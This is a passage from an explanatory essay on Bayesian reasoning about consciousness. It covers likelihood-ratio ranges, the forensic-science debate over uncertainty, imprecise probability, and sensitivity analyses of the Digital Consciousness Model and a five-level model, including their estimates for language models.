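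The choice between a median and a weighted average matters to anyone who wants a probability to act on. If new evidence raised the cognitive complexity stance from 0.57 to 0.99, a weighted average would rise by about 0.04, while the median might not change. A median mostly ignores how confident the minority stances are, and with language models those are the stances that might give someone reason to worry. A posterior of 0.10 would also imply a ratio of about 0.56, which is closer to 1 than the published 0.43.

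Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives a number that doesn't depend on the prior. For theories A and B, it is 10. But this isn't the true overall ratio either, and a single theory with a ratio of 0 makes the result 0, however little weight that theory gets. For example, a theory on which consciousness is impossible without living cells has a ratio of 0 for any chatbot. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the average is also minus infinity, which converts back to a ratio of 0.

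Publishing the ratio for each theory is safer and makes clear that the average depends on the reader's prior and weights. For the 2024 language models, the ratios run from about 0.1 to 6.6. A reader who splits her weight equally between the biological analogy and cognitive complexity stances gets an average posterior of about 0.30 from a prior of 1/6, and about 0.03 from a prior of 0.01.

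## Giving ranges instead of single numbers

The judge of the invented animal thought that 0.4 of non-conscious animals would tend their wounds. If someone asked why she hadn't said 0.35 or 0.45, she probably couldn't answer, and she might be happier with "between 0.3 and 0.5". Suppose she also puts the probability for conscious animals between 0.7 and 0.9. The likelihood ratio is lowest when the top number is as low as she allows and the bottom number as high, which gives 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. It is highest in the opposite case, at 0.9/0.3 = 3.0. She does the same for the other three findings (all the numbers are invented):

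| Finding | P(E given C) | P(E given not-C) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends its wounds | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.4 to 3.0 |
| Trades shock against shelter | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.33 to 8.0 |
| Tends a wound less under anaesthetic | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| Fails to learn across a time gap | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.33 to 0.86 |

The same amount of doubt about a false positive rate changes the likelihood ratio more when the rate is near zero. Her ranges for wound-tending (0.3 to 0.5) and the trade-off (0.1 to 0.3) are both 0.2 wide, but going from the bottom to the top of the range divides the ratio by 1.7 for wound-tending and by 3 for the trade-off. If she had let the trade-off's rate go down to 0.01, its highest likelihood ratio would be 80 instead of 8.

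### Combining the four ranges

The simplest method is to multiply the four lowest ratios together, which gives 0.62, and then the four highest, which gives 74. With her prior of 0.20, the probability that the animal is conscious is then between 13% and 95%.

This range is useful as a bound. If a regulator would protect the animal even at 13%, the judge can stop there. But the range is misleading as a statement of what she expects, because the result would reach either end only if all eight of her probabilities were off by as much as she allows, all in directions that push the result the same way. The range also widens with every finding. Ten findings, each with a ratio between 1 and 4, would give a combined ratio between 1 and about a million.

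The other common method assumes that her errors partly cancel. She treats each ratio's range as a 90% interval, meaning that she is 90% sure of it, and works in logarithms. The midpoints of the log ranges add up. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the half-widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$h = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2 + h_4^2}$$

In natural logs, the midpoints are 0.72, 1.18, 0.64 and −0.63, which add up to 1.92 (after rounding). The half-widths are 0.38, 0.90, 0.64 and 0.47, which combine to 1.26. Converting 1.92 ± 1.26 back from logs gives a total ratio of about 1.9 to 24, and a posterior of 33% to 86%. The middle of the ratio's range on the log scale is 6.8 rather than her earlier 6, because the midpoints aren't exactly her best guesses.

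She should state what she was 90% sure of. Each end of a ratio's range already combines extreme values of two probabilities. If she meant that each of the eight *probabilities* had a 90% interval, and that the eight errors were independent, the total ratio would be about 2.7 to 17 and the posterior 40% to 81%.

The weakest part of both calculations is the assumption of independence. If she underrates what a non-conscious animal can do for one finding, she probably underrates it for the others too. Suppose this is her only doubt, so she keeps her best guesses for conscious animals. If non-conscious animals are as capable as her ranges allow, they tend their wounds with probability 0.5, make the trade-off with probability 0.3, respond to the anaesthetic with probability 0.5 and fail to learn with probability 0.7. The total ratio is then 2.6. If they are as simple as her ranges allow, the probabilities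 are 0.3, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.9, in the same order, and the ratio is 20.

| What she assumes | Total ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| All eight probabilities are at their extremes | 0.62 to 74 | 13% to 95% |
| Four independent 90% intervals, one per ratio | 1.9 to 24 | 33% to 86% |
| Eight independent 90% intervals, one per probability | 2.7 to 17 | 40% to 81% |
| One shared doubt about non-conscious animals | 2.6 to 20 | 39% to 83% |

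So a single doubt that affects all the findings produces a wider range than eight separate doubts. The failure to learn keeps the range from being even wider. More capable animals fail less often, which makes failure weaker evidence against consciousness and offsets part of the change.

None of these ranges corrects for overlap between the findings. If the anaesthetic finding adds nothing once she knows about the wound-tending, as in her earlier figures, the second row of the table becomes 1.2 to 11, with a posterior of 23% to 73%. The extremes in the first row aren't true limits either, since findings that strengthen each other could take the ratio above 74. Treating the ranges as independent also allows some impossible combinations, such as 0.7 of conscious animals tending their wounds while 0.9 of them tend their wounds less under anaesthetic.

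### People's ranges are usually too narrow

When researchers test the ranges people give, the correct answers fall outside them far too often. In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, business students gave ranges they were supposed to be 98% sure of, but around 40% of the correct answers fell outside them.

Experts do better, at least with careful questions. In *Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts* (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, 2010), health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Their 80% intervals contained the true value about 68% of the time. Some experts answered four questions in turn: the lowest realistic value, the highest, the best guess, and how confident they were that the truth lay between the two limits. Others gave limits for a confidence level the researchers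 had set. The four-question version seemed to reduce overconfidence moderately, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true benefit could be close to zero.

The four steps probably help because each question makes the expert think of different reasons. The expert has to imagine non-conscious animals with no grooming reflex to find the lowest realistic false positive rate, and non-conscious animals that groom all the time to find the highest. Someone who starts from a best guess and adds a margin may not imagine either kind of animal. Experts also seem to find it easier to say how sure they are of a range they have already given than to produce one that is exactly 80% likely to contain the true value.

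IDEA, one of the group protocols described earlier, uses these four questions and then rescales everyone's answers to the same confidence level. Suppose the judge gives a lower limit of 0.3, an upper limit of 0.5 and a best guess of 0.4 for the false positive rate of wound-tending, and says she is 70% confident in that range. To get a 90% interval, the coordinator multiplies the distance from her best guess to each limit by 90/70, which gives about 0.27 to 0.53.

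If our judge is as overconfident as those experts, her ranges should be nearly 30% wider on the log scale. Her total ratio of 1.9 to 24 would become 1.3 to 34, and her posterior would range from 25% to 90%. That correction comes from questions about disease and shellfish, and it may well be too small for consciousness. Epidemiologists regularly find out how their predictions turned out, but no judge has been able to check her false positive rate for non-conscious crabs.

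### What a published range includes

A range of 2 to 8 for wound-tending could mean that one person is unsure of the likelihood ratio. It could also mean that two people disagree, one confident that the ratio is 2 and the other that it is 8, in which case neither believes the middle value of 4. If they disagree because they hold different theories of consciousness, more observations of crabs won't resolve the disagreement.

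A fourth possibility is that the judge doubts whether the animal tends its wounds at all. Suppose she keeps her ratio of 2 but, after reading a poor set of studies, is only 80% sure that it does. If it does, her probability of consciousness rises from 0.20 to 0.33. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.2/0.6 and her probability falls to 0.08. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives 0.28. Better studies would remove this doubt, but they wouldn't show how often non-conscious animals tend their wounds.

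The shaded ranges in the Digital Consciousness Model mostly reflect this last kind of doubt. For each stance, Shiller and colleagues plot the spread of results across the random draws of indicators. Because they averaged the experts' answers before drawing, the charts look the same whether two experts are certain of opposite answers or both say 0.5. The ranges are narrower for humans than for the other systems, which Shiller and colleagues attribute partly to less doubt about which indicators humans have and partly to the smaller number of experts. Since having fewer experts can narrow a range, its width isn't a good guide to how much anyone knows.

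When the team combines the stances, disagreement between theories widens the ranges. The combined results for chickens have roughly two humps, one from stances that give chickens a low probability and one from stances that give them a high one. The published median of 0.49 lies between the humps, so it would be a mistake to read it as a best guess with some error on either side.

The interactive tool that Chandaria and colleagues made for the five-level model gives 89% intervals, but it varies only the prior at the fifth level, which concerns how an organism is coupled to its environment. They fixed the likelihoods for simplicity. They consider the interval useful because it shows doubt about the prior that a single number would hide. They explain that the interval is too narrow to see in most of their examples because strong evidence makes the result less sensitive to the prior.

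A reader could easily mistake a narrow interval for a reliable result. Suppose a judge fixed her total likelihood ratio at 6 and let her prior range from 0.1 to 0.3. Her posterior would range from 40% to 72%. With a careless ratio of 600, the same priors would give 98.5% to 99.6%. The interval would be about 30 times narrower just because the ratio was larger, whether or not she had any reason for choosing the larger ratio.

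The Digital Consciousness Model includes a lot of uncertainty about its likelihoods. A "strongly demanding" feature has an average false positive rate of 0.11, but the team's settings imply a 90% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.30. With P(F given C) at its average of 0.75, the ratio for a strongly supportive feature could be anywhere from 2.5 to more than 70, though the published value is 6.7. The charts don't show this uncertainty because each run reports only an average probability of consciousness. Shiller and colleagues say future versions could analyse the whole distribution.

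### The dispute in forensic science

Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether to report uncertainty about a likelihood ratio at all. Many of them, especially in Europe, use these ratios to report evidence to courts, for instance when glass on a suspect's pullover resembles the glass of a broken window. Some experts want to add an interval to the number.

Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, argue that experts shouldn't give ranges for probabilities, because of what a probability is. Suppose you can choose between a prize if it rains tomorrow and the same prize with a known chance *p*. If you adjust *p* until you no longer care which you get, that value of *p* is your probability of rain. It is a single number, and having two would mean having two different degrees of belief in the same thing. On this view, an expert *assigns* a probability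 rather than estimating it, so there is no true value for an interval to contain. A range is then an unfinished answer, an example of what Biedermann (2016) calls incomplete probability elicitation.

This fits consciousness in one way, since nobody thinks the judge is trying to guess a measured ratio. But the lottery works less well. To find her false positive rate, she would have to bet that an animal tends its wounds, with the bet called off if the animal is conscious, and nobody could ever tell whether to call it off. She can imagine the bet, but she can't rely on the prospect of losing money to sharpen her answer.

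If the expert gives only one number, her doubt has to go into the number itself. Slooten and Berger (2017), in *Response paper to "The likelihood of encapsulating all uncertainty"*, show how this works. Suppose a criminal and a suspect share some characteristic, and an expert checks a sample of other people, finding *m* with the characteristic and *n* without it. If she started out thinking that every frequency was equally likely, her ratio is

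$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{m + n + 3}{m + 2}$$

With no sample, the ratio is 1.5. If nobody in the sample has the characteristic, the ratio rises to 6.5 after 10 people and 501.5 after 1,000. Scarce data keep the ratio near 1, so the expert doesn't need an interval to warn the court that she knows little.

The judge of the invented animal can treat her shared doubt in a similar way. Suppose she thinks non-conscious animals are equally likely to be as capable as she allows or as simple as she allows. She should then calculate the probability of all four findings together in each case and average the two results, which gives about 0.030. Her best guesses for conscious animals multiply to 0.134, so the ratio is about 4.5 and her posterior is 0.53, compared with 6 and 0.60 when she simply multiplied her best guesses. Even someone who won't publish a range therefore has a reason to think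 about one, because doubts that affect several findings at once change the single number.

A single likelihood ratio doesn't show how easily new data would change it. Slooten and Berger discuss an example from Martire and colleagues, in which a criminal in an American city writes "colour" and so does the suspect. One expert finds 3 people who write "colour" in a sample of 497. Another assumes that all British people write "colour" and nobody else does, so she can use a larger sample, in which 98 of 9,997 people are British. Both experts get a ratio of 100. If 100 new records contained four people who write "colour", all of them British, the first expert's ratio would fall to 67 and the second's only to 97.

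Slooten and Berger accept that this difference matters, for instance when deciding whether to collect more data. They deny that the difference is uncertainty about the ratio, because the ratio already sums up what the expert knows now. They also insist that experts disclose their models and assumptions, because nobody can examine a likelihood ratio without them. For example, the second expert's number is steadier only if her assumption about spelling is right.

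In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) argue that nothing in Bayesian decision theory justifies the forensic practice of replacing a juror's likelihood ratio with an expert's. Under Bayes' rule, the juror, who makes the decision, multiplies her own prior odds by her own likelihood ratio. That ratio depends on which innocent explanations she takes seriously and how much weight she gives each, which the expert can't know. So even an expert who has no doubt about her own number should tell the juror how different it could be under other reasonable assumptions.

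Lund and Iyer tested this on glass, using 49 measurements from one pane and data on 2,269 pieces. Textbook examples assume that measurements from a single pane follow a normal curve, but normal curves are a tiny fraction of those that a standard statistical test couldn't rule out. Lund and Iyer considered curves of many shapes that passed the test, and the choice among them substantially changed the ratio, although all of them fitted the data. In a second example, they compared simulated fingerprints from different fingers 100,000 times and never got a similarity score above 36. For a score of 37, the counts alone would make the bottom number zero. Any finite ratio for that score therefore depends on the curve someone chose to draw beyond the data, and for consciousness there are no counts for any score.

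Their remedy is to list sets of assumptions from the weakest to the strongest and give the range of ratios for each, which they call an assumptions lattice and an uncertainty pyramid. For wound-tending, with P(E given C) held at 0.8, it might look like this (again with invented numbers):

| What the reader accepts about non-conscious animals of this kind | False positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
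| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 0.8 or more |
| Some groom their wounds by reflex, but some don't | 0.1 to 0.8 | 1 to 8 |
| The reflex is about as common as in related species | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 2.7 |

A reader who rejects the comparison with related species can use the middle row. With a single interval of 1.6 to 2.7, she wouldn't know the interval depended on that comparison.

Other forensic scientists rejected this argument. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, replied that it comes from a lack of understanding of the likelihood ratio paradigm. They said that courts already question experts about the basis of their numbers, and that nobody wants jurors to accept a ratio without thinking. Taylor and Balding, in *How can courts take into account the uncertainty in a likelihood ratio?*, grant that intervals and error rates can help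 in disciplines that claim to identify the source of a trace, but they oppose requiring them for likelihood ratios. Supporters of the ratio also disagree with one another. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016), a reply to Taroni and colleagues, agrees with them that the ratio is the best way to evaluate forensic evidence but takes a different view of uncertainty. More recently, Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, have restated the division of labour that Lund and Iyer reject, in which the expert supplies the ratio and the court supplies the prior odds.

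For consciousness, Lund and Iyer seem to have the better case whenever someone publishes a ratio for others to use. Readers of a ratio for crabs may have quite different ideas of what a non-conscious crab would be like, whereas glass experts agree about what a window is even if they disagree about the shape of a curve. The readers also have no lawyer to cross-examine the judge for them. When the judge is making up her own mind, Slooten and Berger give good advice, which is to average over her doubts and use the resulting number.

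### Can a belief itself be a range?

Taroni and colleagues assume that everyone has a point at which the two lotteries seem equally good, but some philosophers and statisticians doubt this. In the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 theory of imprecise probability, the highest price at which a person would buy a bet can be lower than the lowest price at which she would sell it. If the bet pays 1 when crabs are conscious, she might buy it for up to 0.2, sell it for 0.7 or more, and do neither at prices in between. Her belief is then the whole range from 0.2 to 0.7.

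The philosopher James Joyce defends giving ranges, arguing that weak evidence doesn't justify a definite number. For example, one coin might have come up heads in half of 1,000 tosses, while another, of unknown bias, has never been tossed. Someone who gives both a 0.5 probability of heads seems to leave out an important difference. A defender of single numbers can reply, much as Slooten and Berger do, that the difference lies in how much new evidence should change each probability. Ten heads in a row should hardly change it for the first coin but should greatly raise it for the second.

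Adam Elga's objection to ranges is about decisions. Suppose someone offers you two bets on a claim, one straight after the other. In the first, you lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false. In the second, you win $15 if it is true and lose $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, so it would be foolish to turn both down. Suppose also that your belief in the claim is the range 33% to 86%. At 86% the first bet loses money on average, and at 33% the second one does. If you accept only bets that make money on average at every probability in your range, you will refuse both. Someone with a single probability always has reason to accept at least one. Supporters of ranges can adopt a different decision rule, such as planning for both bets together, but Elga argues that the available rules either fail to solve the problem or have implausible consequences.

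Roger White objects to how ranges change when you learn something. Suppose someone who knows whether crabs are conscious writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, covers the original markings and tosses it. You see "conscious" showing, so the coin landed heads if and only if crabs are conscious. If your probability that crabs are conscious was the range 10% to 90%, it stays there, and your probability that the coin landed heads must change from exactly 50% to that same range. The same would have happened if the other side had come up, so you could have known in advance that looking would make you vaguer about a fair coin. Joyce accepts this result because seeing the coin links how it landed to a question you know very little about.

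Adopting a very wide prior because evidence about consciousness is lacking creates a further problem. A likelihood ratio multiplies both ends of a range of odds by the same amount, so it moves the range without narrowing it on the log scale. A prior of 1% to 90% with a ratio of 6 becomes 6% to 98%, and a prior of 0% to 100% stays the same whatever the evidence. Raising the 1% end to 99% would take a combined ratio of about 9,800. The four findings about the invented animal give a combined ratio of at most 74, even if the judge uses the most favourable value of every number.

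## Testing which numbers drive the result

The judge's answer of 60% for the invented animal depends on nine numbers: a prior and two probabilities for each of the four findings. She can't check any of them against the truth, but she can find which ones would change her answer if they were wrong. She does this through sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs or structure of an estimate to see how far the result moves. It makes sense to start with the easy tests because they sometimes make the harder ones unnecessary.

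### Changing one number at a time

The simplest test changes one input and holds the others fixed. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) calls this a one-way analysis. The judge already has a range for each likelihood ratio. Suppose she would also accept any prior between 5% and 50%.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Posterior over that range | Value that gives 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
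| Wound-tending ratio | 2 | 1.4 to 3.0 | 51% to 69% | 1.33 |
| Trade-off ratio | 3 | 1.33 to 8.0 | 40% to 80% | 2 |
| Anaesthetic ratio | 2 | 1.0 to 3.6 | 43% to 73% | 1.33 |
| Failure-to-learn ratio | 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.86 | 50% to 72% | 0.33 |
| Prior | 20% | 5% to 50% | 24% to 86% | 14% |

The prior matters most, followed by the trade-off finding, which stands out from the other findings only because she was least sure about it. She multiplies the four ratios together, so doubling any one of them would raise the posterior to 75%. If she had overconfidently given the trade-off a range of 2.5 to 3.5, it would have looked like the least important of the four.

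Most of her doubt about the trade-off concerns its false positive rate. Call that rate *x* and keep her other eight numbers. The probability that the animal is conscious and shows all four findings is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.02688. The probability that it isn't conscious and shows them anyway is 0.8 × 0.4 × *x* × 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.0896*x*. So

$$P(C \mid \text{all four findings}) = \frac{0.02688}{0.02688 + 0.0896x} = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + x}$$

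Her guess of 0.2 gives 60%. A rate of 0.3 would give 50%, and a rate of 0.1 would give 75%.

The same is true of Bayesian networks, which are larger models built from linked conditional probabilities. In such a network, the probability of any combination of facts is a straight-line function of each single input (Chan and Darwiche, 2012, *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*). A posterior is therefore one straight-line function divided by another, and three exact runs of the model are enough to draw the whole curve of how it changes with one input.

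Their work also provides a limit that requires no runs at all. When one probability changes, no result in the model can move further in log odds than that probability did. Raising *x* from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies its odds by about 1.7. The odds that the animal is conscious can't fall by more than the same factor, so the posterior can't drop below about 47%. (It actually drops to 50%.)

### The value at which the answer changes

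Often the judge only needs to know whether her answer could cross some threshold, not how far it could move. An input's break-even value is the value at which the conclusion or decision would change.

Suppose a regulator protects any animal with more than a 10% chance of being conscious. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the judge's prior odds are 1 to 4, so her total ratio must exceed (1/9)/(1/4) = 0.44 for the animal to be protected. Her estimate is 6, and even the lowest ratio her ranges allow, 0.62, gives a posterior of 13%. A regulator who accepts her prior and her ranges can therefore protect the animal without settling the exact ratio for each finding.

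Some errors couldn't change this decision, however large. The trade-off's false positive rate, *x*, would have to be 2.7 to bring the posterior down to 10% on its own, and a probability can't exceed 1. If every non-conscious animal made the trade-off, the posterior would still be 23%.

The prior could change the decision. With a total ratio of 6, any prior below about 1.8% gives a posterior below the decision threshold. With the worst-case ratio of 0.62, any prior below about 15% falls short.

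For a regulator who acts only above 50%, the break-even values for the trade-off and anaesthetic ratios would fall well inside the judge's ranges, and the one for the failure-to-learn ratio would fall right at the edge of its range. The estimate therefore leaves this regulator's decision open, although it settles the first regulator's.

Working back to the prior in this way has a name and a history. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace it to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 turned Bayes' rule around:

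$$\text{prior odds needed} = \frac{\text{posterior odds}}{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

Good's example was a test of extra-sensory perception in which a person names *n* random digits correctly. This was certain to happen if she has the power and had a probability of 1 in 10ⁿ if she was guessing, so the likelihood ratio is 10ⁿ. Believers and sceptics will never agree on a prior, but they can agree on how much the result should change their odds. After 20 correct digits, anyone whose prior odds were above 1 in 10²⁰ should think the power more likely than not to exist. After three, anyone whose prior odds were below 1 in 1,000 can still reject it.

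Good's method, which he called the device of imaginary results, doesn't require real results. Someone who says the chance that crabs are conscious is one in a million can imagine findings with a combined likelihood ratio of 10,000 in favor of consciousness. By Bayes' rule, those findings should raise her probability to only about 1%. If they would convince her, her prior was higher than one in a million.

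The same calculation works for each stance in the Digital Consciousness Model. Under the cognitive complexity stance, the ratio for 2024 language models was about 6.6, so a reader who accepts that stance should think they are more likely conscious than not if her prior was above about 13%. Under the biological analogy stance, the ratio was about 0.1, so her prior would have to be above about 91%.

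Someone who says "this conclusion needs a prior above 13%" shows her critics what she would have to defend, without claiming that 13% is right. Held and colleagues report an objection that working backward like this is cheating, because people can pick whatever prior produces the answer they want. It would be cheating if they adopted the prior only because it produced that answer.

### Changing two numbers together

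The prior and the trade-off ratio had the largest effects separately. Together they have these:

| | Trade-off ratio 1.33 | Trade-off ratio 3 | Trade-off ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 5% | 12% | 24% | 46% |
| Prior 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Prior 50% | 73% | 86% | 94% |

Testing ratios in pairs can also show that a conclusion is less secure than it looked. Moving any one of the four ratios to the worst end of its range doesn't bring the posterior below one in three, but moving the trade-off ratio and any one of the others together does.

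Because the judge simply multiplies, the effect of two changes on the log odds is always the sum of their separate effects. This isn't true of more complicated models. In one of Chan and Darwiche's examples, people have seen smoke and are leaving a building, and the model gives a probability of 2.87% that someone has tampered with the fire alarm. The only way to lower that to 1% by changing a single number is to reduce the prior probability of tampering from 2% to 0.7%. Changing several of the numbers for how the alarm responds to fire and tampering would also work, but a modeller who changed them one at a time might conclude that they don't matter, because none of them is enough alone.

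In another of their examples, a woman has a positive blood test for pregnancy and a negative urine test, and the probability that she is pregnant is 90%. Cutting the blood test's false positive rate from 10% to 5% would raise this to 95%. By their formula, even cutting its false negative rate from 30% to zero wouldn't be enough on its own. A smaller cut in the false positive rate, to 5.8%, is enough if the false negative rate also falls to 19.1%.

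### Changing everything at random

A computer can draw a random value for every input, calculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times. Suppose each of the judge's eight probabilities is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, independently of the others, and her prior stays at 20%. By a rough calculation, 90% of the draws would give a posterior between 41% and 79%, and about 80% would give one above 50%.

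This is close to the range she got by treating the eight probabilities as independent 90% intervals. In the draws, about half of the variance in the log of the total ratio comes from the trade-off, a quarter from the anaesthetic finding, 16% from the failure to learn and 10% from wound-tending. The trade-off's false positive rate accounts for 35% of the variance by itself, so if she has time to think harder about one number, it should probably be that one. But even if she learned that the rate was exactly 0.2, her range would narrow only to about 43% to 75%.

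If the prior also varies between 5% and 50%, evenly on the log-odds scale, it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total variance.

Random draws would almost never produce the worst-case 13%, so a cautious regulator should look at that figure separately. The judge's doubt about how capable non-conscious animals are affects all four findings, so she should draw one value for that capability and use it for all four.

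*Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* finds that experiments with random variation don't decisively support the idea that Bayesian networks aren't very sensitive to inaccurate inputs. Those experiments had led some researchers to suggest it.

### Changing the structure

All these tests assume that the four ratios should be multiplied. If the anaesthetic finding adds no evidence once she knows about the wound-tending, as in her earlier figures, the total ratio is 3 and the posterior is 43%.

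She may also have left out a kind of non-conscious animal. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a non-conscious animal is a perfect mimic, which shows all four findings as often as a conscious animal would, and that her original numbers describe the other non-conscious animals. Conscious animals show all four findings with probability 0.1344, and ordinary non-conscious ones with probability 0.0224. The average for non-conscious animals is now 0.9 × 0.0224 + 0.1 × 0.1344 = 0.0336, so the ratio falls from 6 to 4 and the posterior falls to 50%. With both the overlap and the mimics, the ratio is 2.5 and the posterior is 38%.

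These tests take more thought than the others because she has no list of structures to work through and has to think of a mimic before she can test for it.

### Tests of the Digital Consciousness Model

Shiller and colleagues ran their model with five priors. The baseline averages 1/6, and the others average 10%, 50% (held loosely), 50% (held firmly) and 90%. The posteriors changed a lot, but the four systems stayed in the same order (humans, chickens, language models, ELIZA). With one exception, changing the prior also didn't change whether the evidence raised or lowered the probability of consciousness for each system on each stance.

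Finding that the prior changes neither the order of the systems nor the direction of the update is less reassuring than it sounds, because Bayes' rule guarantees both on any single stance. All the systems start from the same prior, so the one with the highest ratio must finish highest, and a ratio above 1 raises any prior. An average over stances could behave differently. Suppose system X has a ratio of 100 on one stance and 0.1 on another, while system Y has a ratio of 3 on both. With equal weights and a prior of 1%, X averages 25% and Y 3%. With a prior of 90%, X averages 74% and Y 96%, so the order reverses and the evidence lowers X's probability instead of raising it.

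The model's headline figures seem to be medians of pooled runs. Changing the prior multiplies the odds in every run by the same factor, so the middle run stays in the middle and the medians keep their order. The unchanged order is therefore mostly a result of arithmetic, and gives little reason to trust the model's other numbers.

The exception is language models on the general recurrent processing stance. The evidence counted for consciousness under the loose 50% prior and against it under the firm one. Shiller and colleagues suggest that this reflects uncertainty within the stance, which has more effect when the prior is loose. But when a model assesses one system at a time, as theirs did, only the prior's average should affect the probability that the system is conscious. Random variation between runs seems a more likely explanation, since the evidence on this stance is close to neutral.

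Their other main test was more informative. They collapsed the nine grades of support and demandingness into five, turning "overwhelming" into "strong" and "moderate" into "weak", and reran the model for 11 of the 13 stances. The evidence still pointed the same way for each system, but often much less strongly. On global workspace theory, the posterior probability of consciousness fell from about 0.80 to about 0.40 for humans and from about 0.57 to about 0.30 for chickens. The likelihood ratio for human consciousness fell from 20 to about 3.3.

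Shiller and colleagues describe their estimates as largely robust to this change, but acknowledge that the coarser grades can't capture the more extreme results. "Largely robust" seems generous when the model's result for humans changes from probably conscious to probably not conscious. The test also only weakens the ratios, so smaller updates were almost inevitable. The ratio for a feature that is overwhelmingly supportive and overwhelmingly demanding drops from 45 to 6.7, and the ratio for one that is moderate on both scales drops from 2.4 to about 1.2. A fairer test would also have tried stronger values, for instance by changing "strong" to "overwhelming".

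They leave several other tests to future work, including giving the existing grades different values, letting features be correlated or come in degrees, and running the model separately on each expert's answers. They also haven't tested how a missing theory would affect the results, but they suggest inventing an "Unknown Theory X" for each run by picking features at random and giving them random grades. This would show how much the results depend on the particular 13 stances, though it couldn't represent a theory that relies on a feature that isn't on the list.

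### The five-level model

Chandaria and colleagues built their model partly to show where disagreements come from, which makes it a good case for sensitivity analysis. Its five levels run from the coarsest description of a system to the finest.

| Level | What the description covers | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural | What the system does | 9 | Unprompted behaviour |
| 2. Computational | The algorithms it runs | 7 | Self-model |
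| 3. Causal-structural | How its physical parts affect one another | 7 | Physical integration |
| 4. Organismic | How it keeps itself going | 6 | Internal regulation |
| 5. Organism-environment | How it engages with its surroundings | 8 | Developmental history |

There are 37 indicators in total. Each level leaves out detail that the next one includes. For example, many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and many physical structures can run the same algorithm.

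Each level *i* has a yes-or-no variable, *Cᵢ*, for whether the system meets the requirements of theories at that level. The variables form a chain from level 5 to level 1. By default, the probability that a system meets the level 4 requirements is 0.8 if it meets the level 5 requirements and 0.2 if it doesn't. The same probabilities apply at each later step. Each indicator is direct evidence about its own level and indirect evidence about the others.

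The indirect evidence weakens quickly with each level. Knowing for certain that a system meets the requirements at one level gives a likelihood ratio of 4 for the next finer level, about 2.1 for the one after that, and 1.6 for the third. From level 1 to level 5, the ratio is only 1.3.

Chandaria and colleagues also describe a stricter chain, in which meeting the requirements at a finer level guarantees meeting them at every coarser one. Under that rule, people who agree on the evidence and the model's numbers cannot become more confident as they move to theories at finer levels. Chandaria and colleagues prefer the looser chain because a patient with complete locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but too paralysed to show any behaviour, meets the requirements at level 2 but not at level 1.

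The final result is a weighted average:

$$P(C \mid E) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i \, P(C_i \mid E)$$

Here *wᵢ* is the reader's credence that level *i* is the one that matters. The paper illustrates the model with invented indicator settings for each system. It compares equal weights with two alternatives, one with 40% on each of levels 1 and 2, and one with 40% on each of levels 4 and 5.

| Invented case | Equal weights | Mostly levels 1 and 2 | Mostly levels 4 and 5 |
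|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
| Language model, optimist's reading | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| About half the indicators, at random | 0.294 | 0.347 | 0.275 |
| Language model, sceptic's reading | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

A human with every indicator scores 1.000, and a thermostat with two scores 0.000, whatever the weights.

The optimist and the sceptic assess the same current language models. The optimist grants most of the behavioural indicators and five of the seven computational ones, citing research that found structures resembling a global workspace inside these models. She concedes almost everything at levels 3 to 5. The sceptic grants only that the models can pass conversational tests of consciousness, which he thinks they were in effect trained to pass.

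With equal weights, levels 1 and 2 together have 40% of the weight, and the optimist's figure is 0.397. When they have 80%, it is 0.793. The model must therefore put the probability that the system meets the requirements near 1 at those two levels and near 0 at the other three. On the optimist's reading, a person's answer is almost exactly the weight she puts on levels 1 and 2, so she needs at least slightly more than half her weight there to conclude that the system is more likely conscious than not. Small changes to the evidence would hardly matter, because the probability at each level is already close to 0 or 1.

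Chandaria and colleagues explain the gap between the fly and the optimist's language model partly by the direction of the chain. They argue that finer organisation makes coarser organisation probable, while coarser organisation is much weaker evidence for finer organisation, and they deny that this is an artefact of the model. But the default links create little of this asymmetry. If two neighbouring levels both start at a probability of 0.5, learning that the system meets the requirements at either one raises the probability for the other to 0.8. A low starting probability at level 5 would create some asymmetry. The invented settings probably matter more, since the fly gets about half of the indicators at each of the three coarser levels, while the optimist's language model gets none at levels 3 and 4.

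The figures for language models run from 0.001 to 0.793. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this spread shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions, and is not an empirically established range for the probability of consciousness. Inventing other readings could widen or narrow it. The spread also comes from changing only the indicator settings and the weights, while the likelihoods, which are stronger than those in the Digital Consciousness Model, stayed the same.

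### How an answer can be stable and wrong

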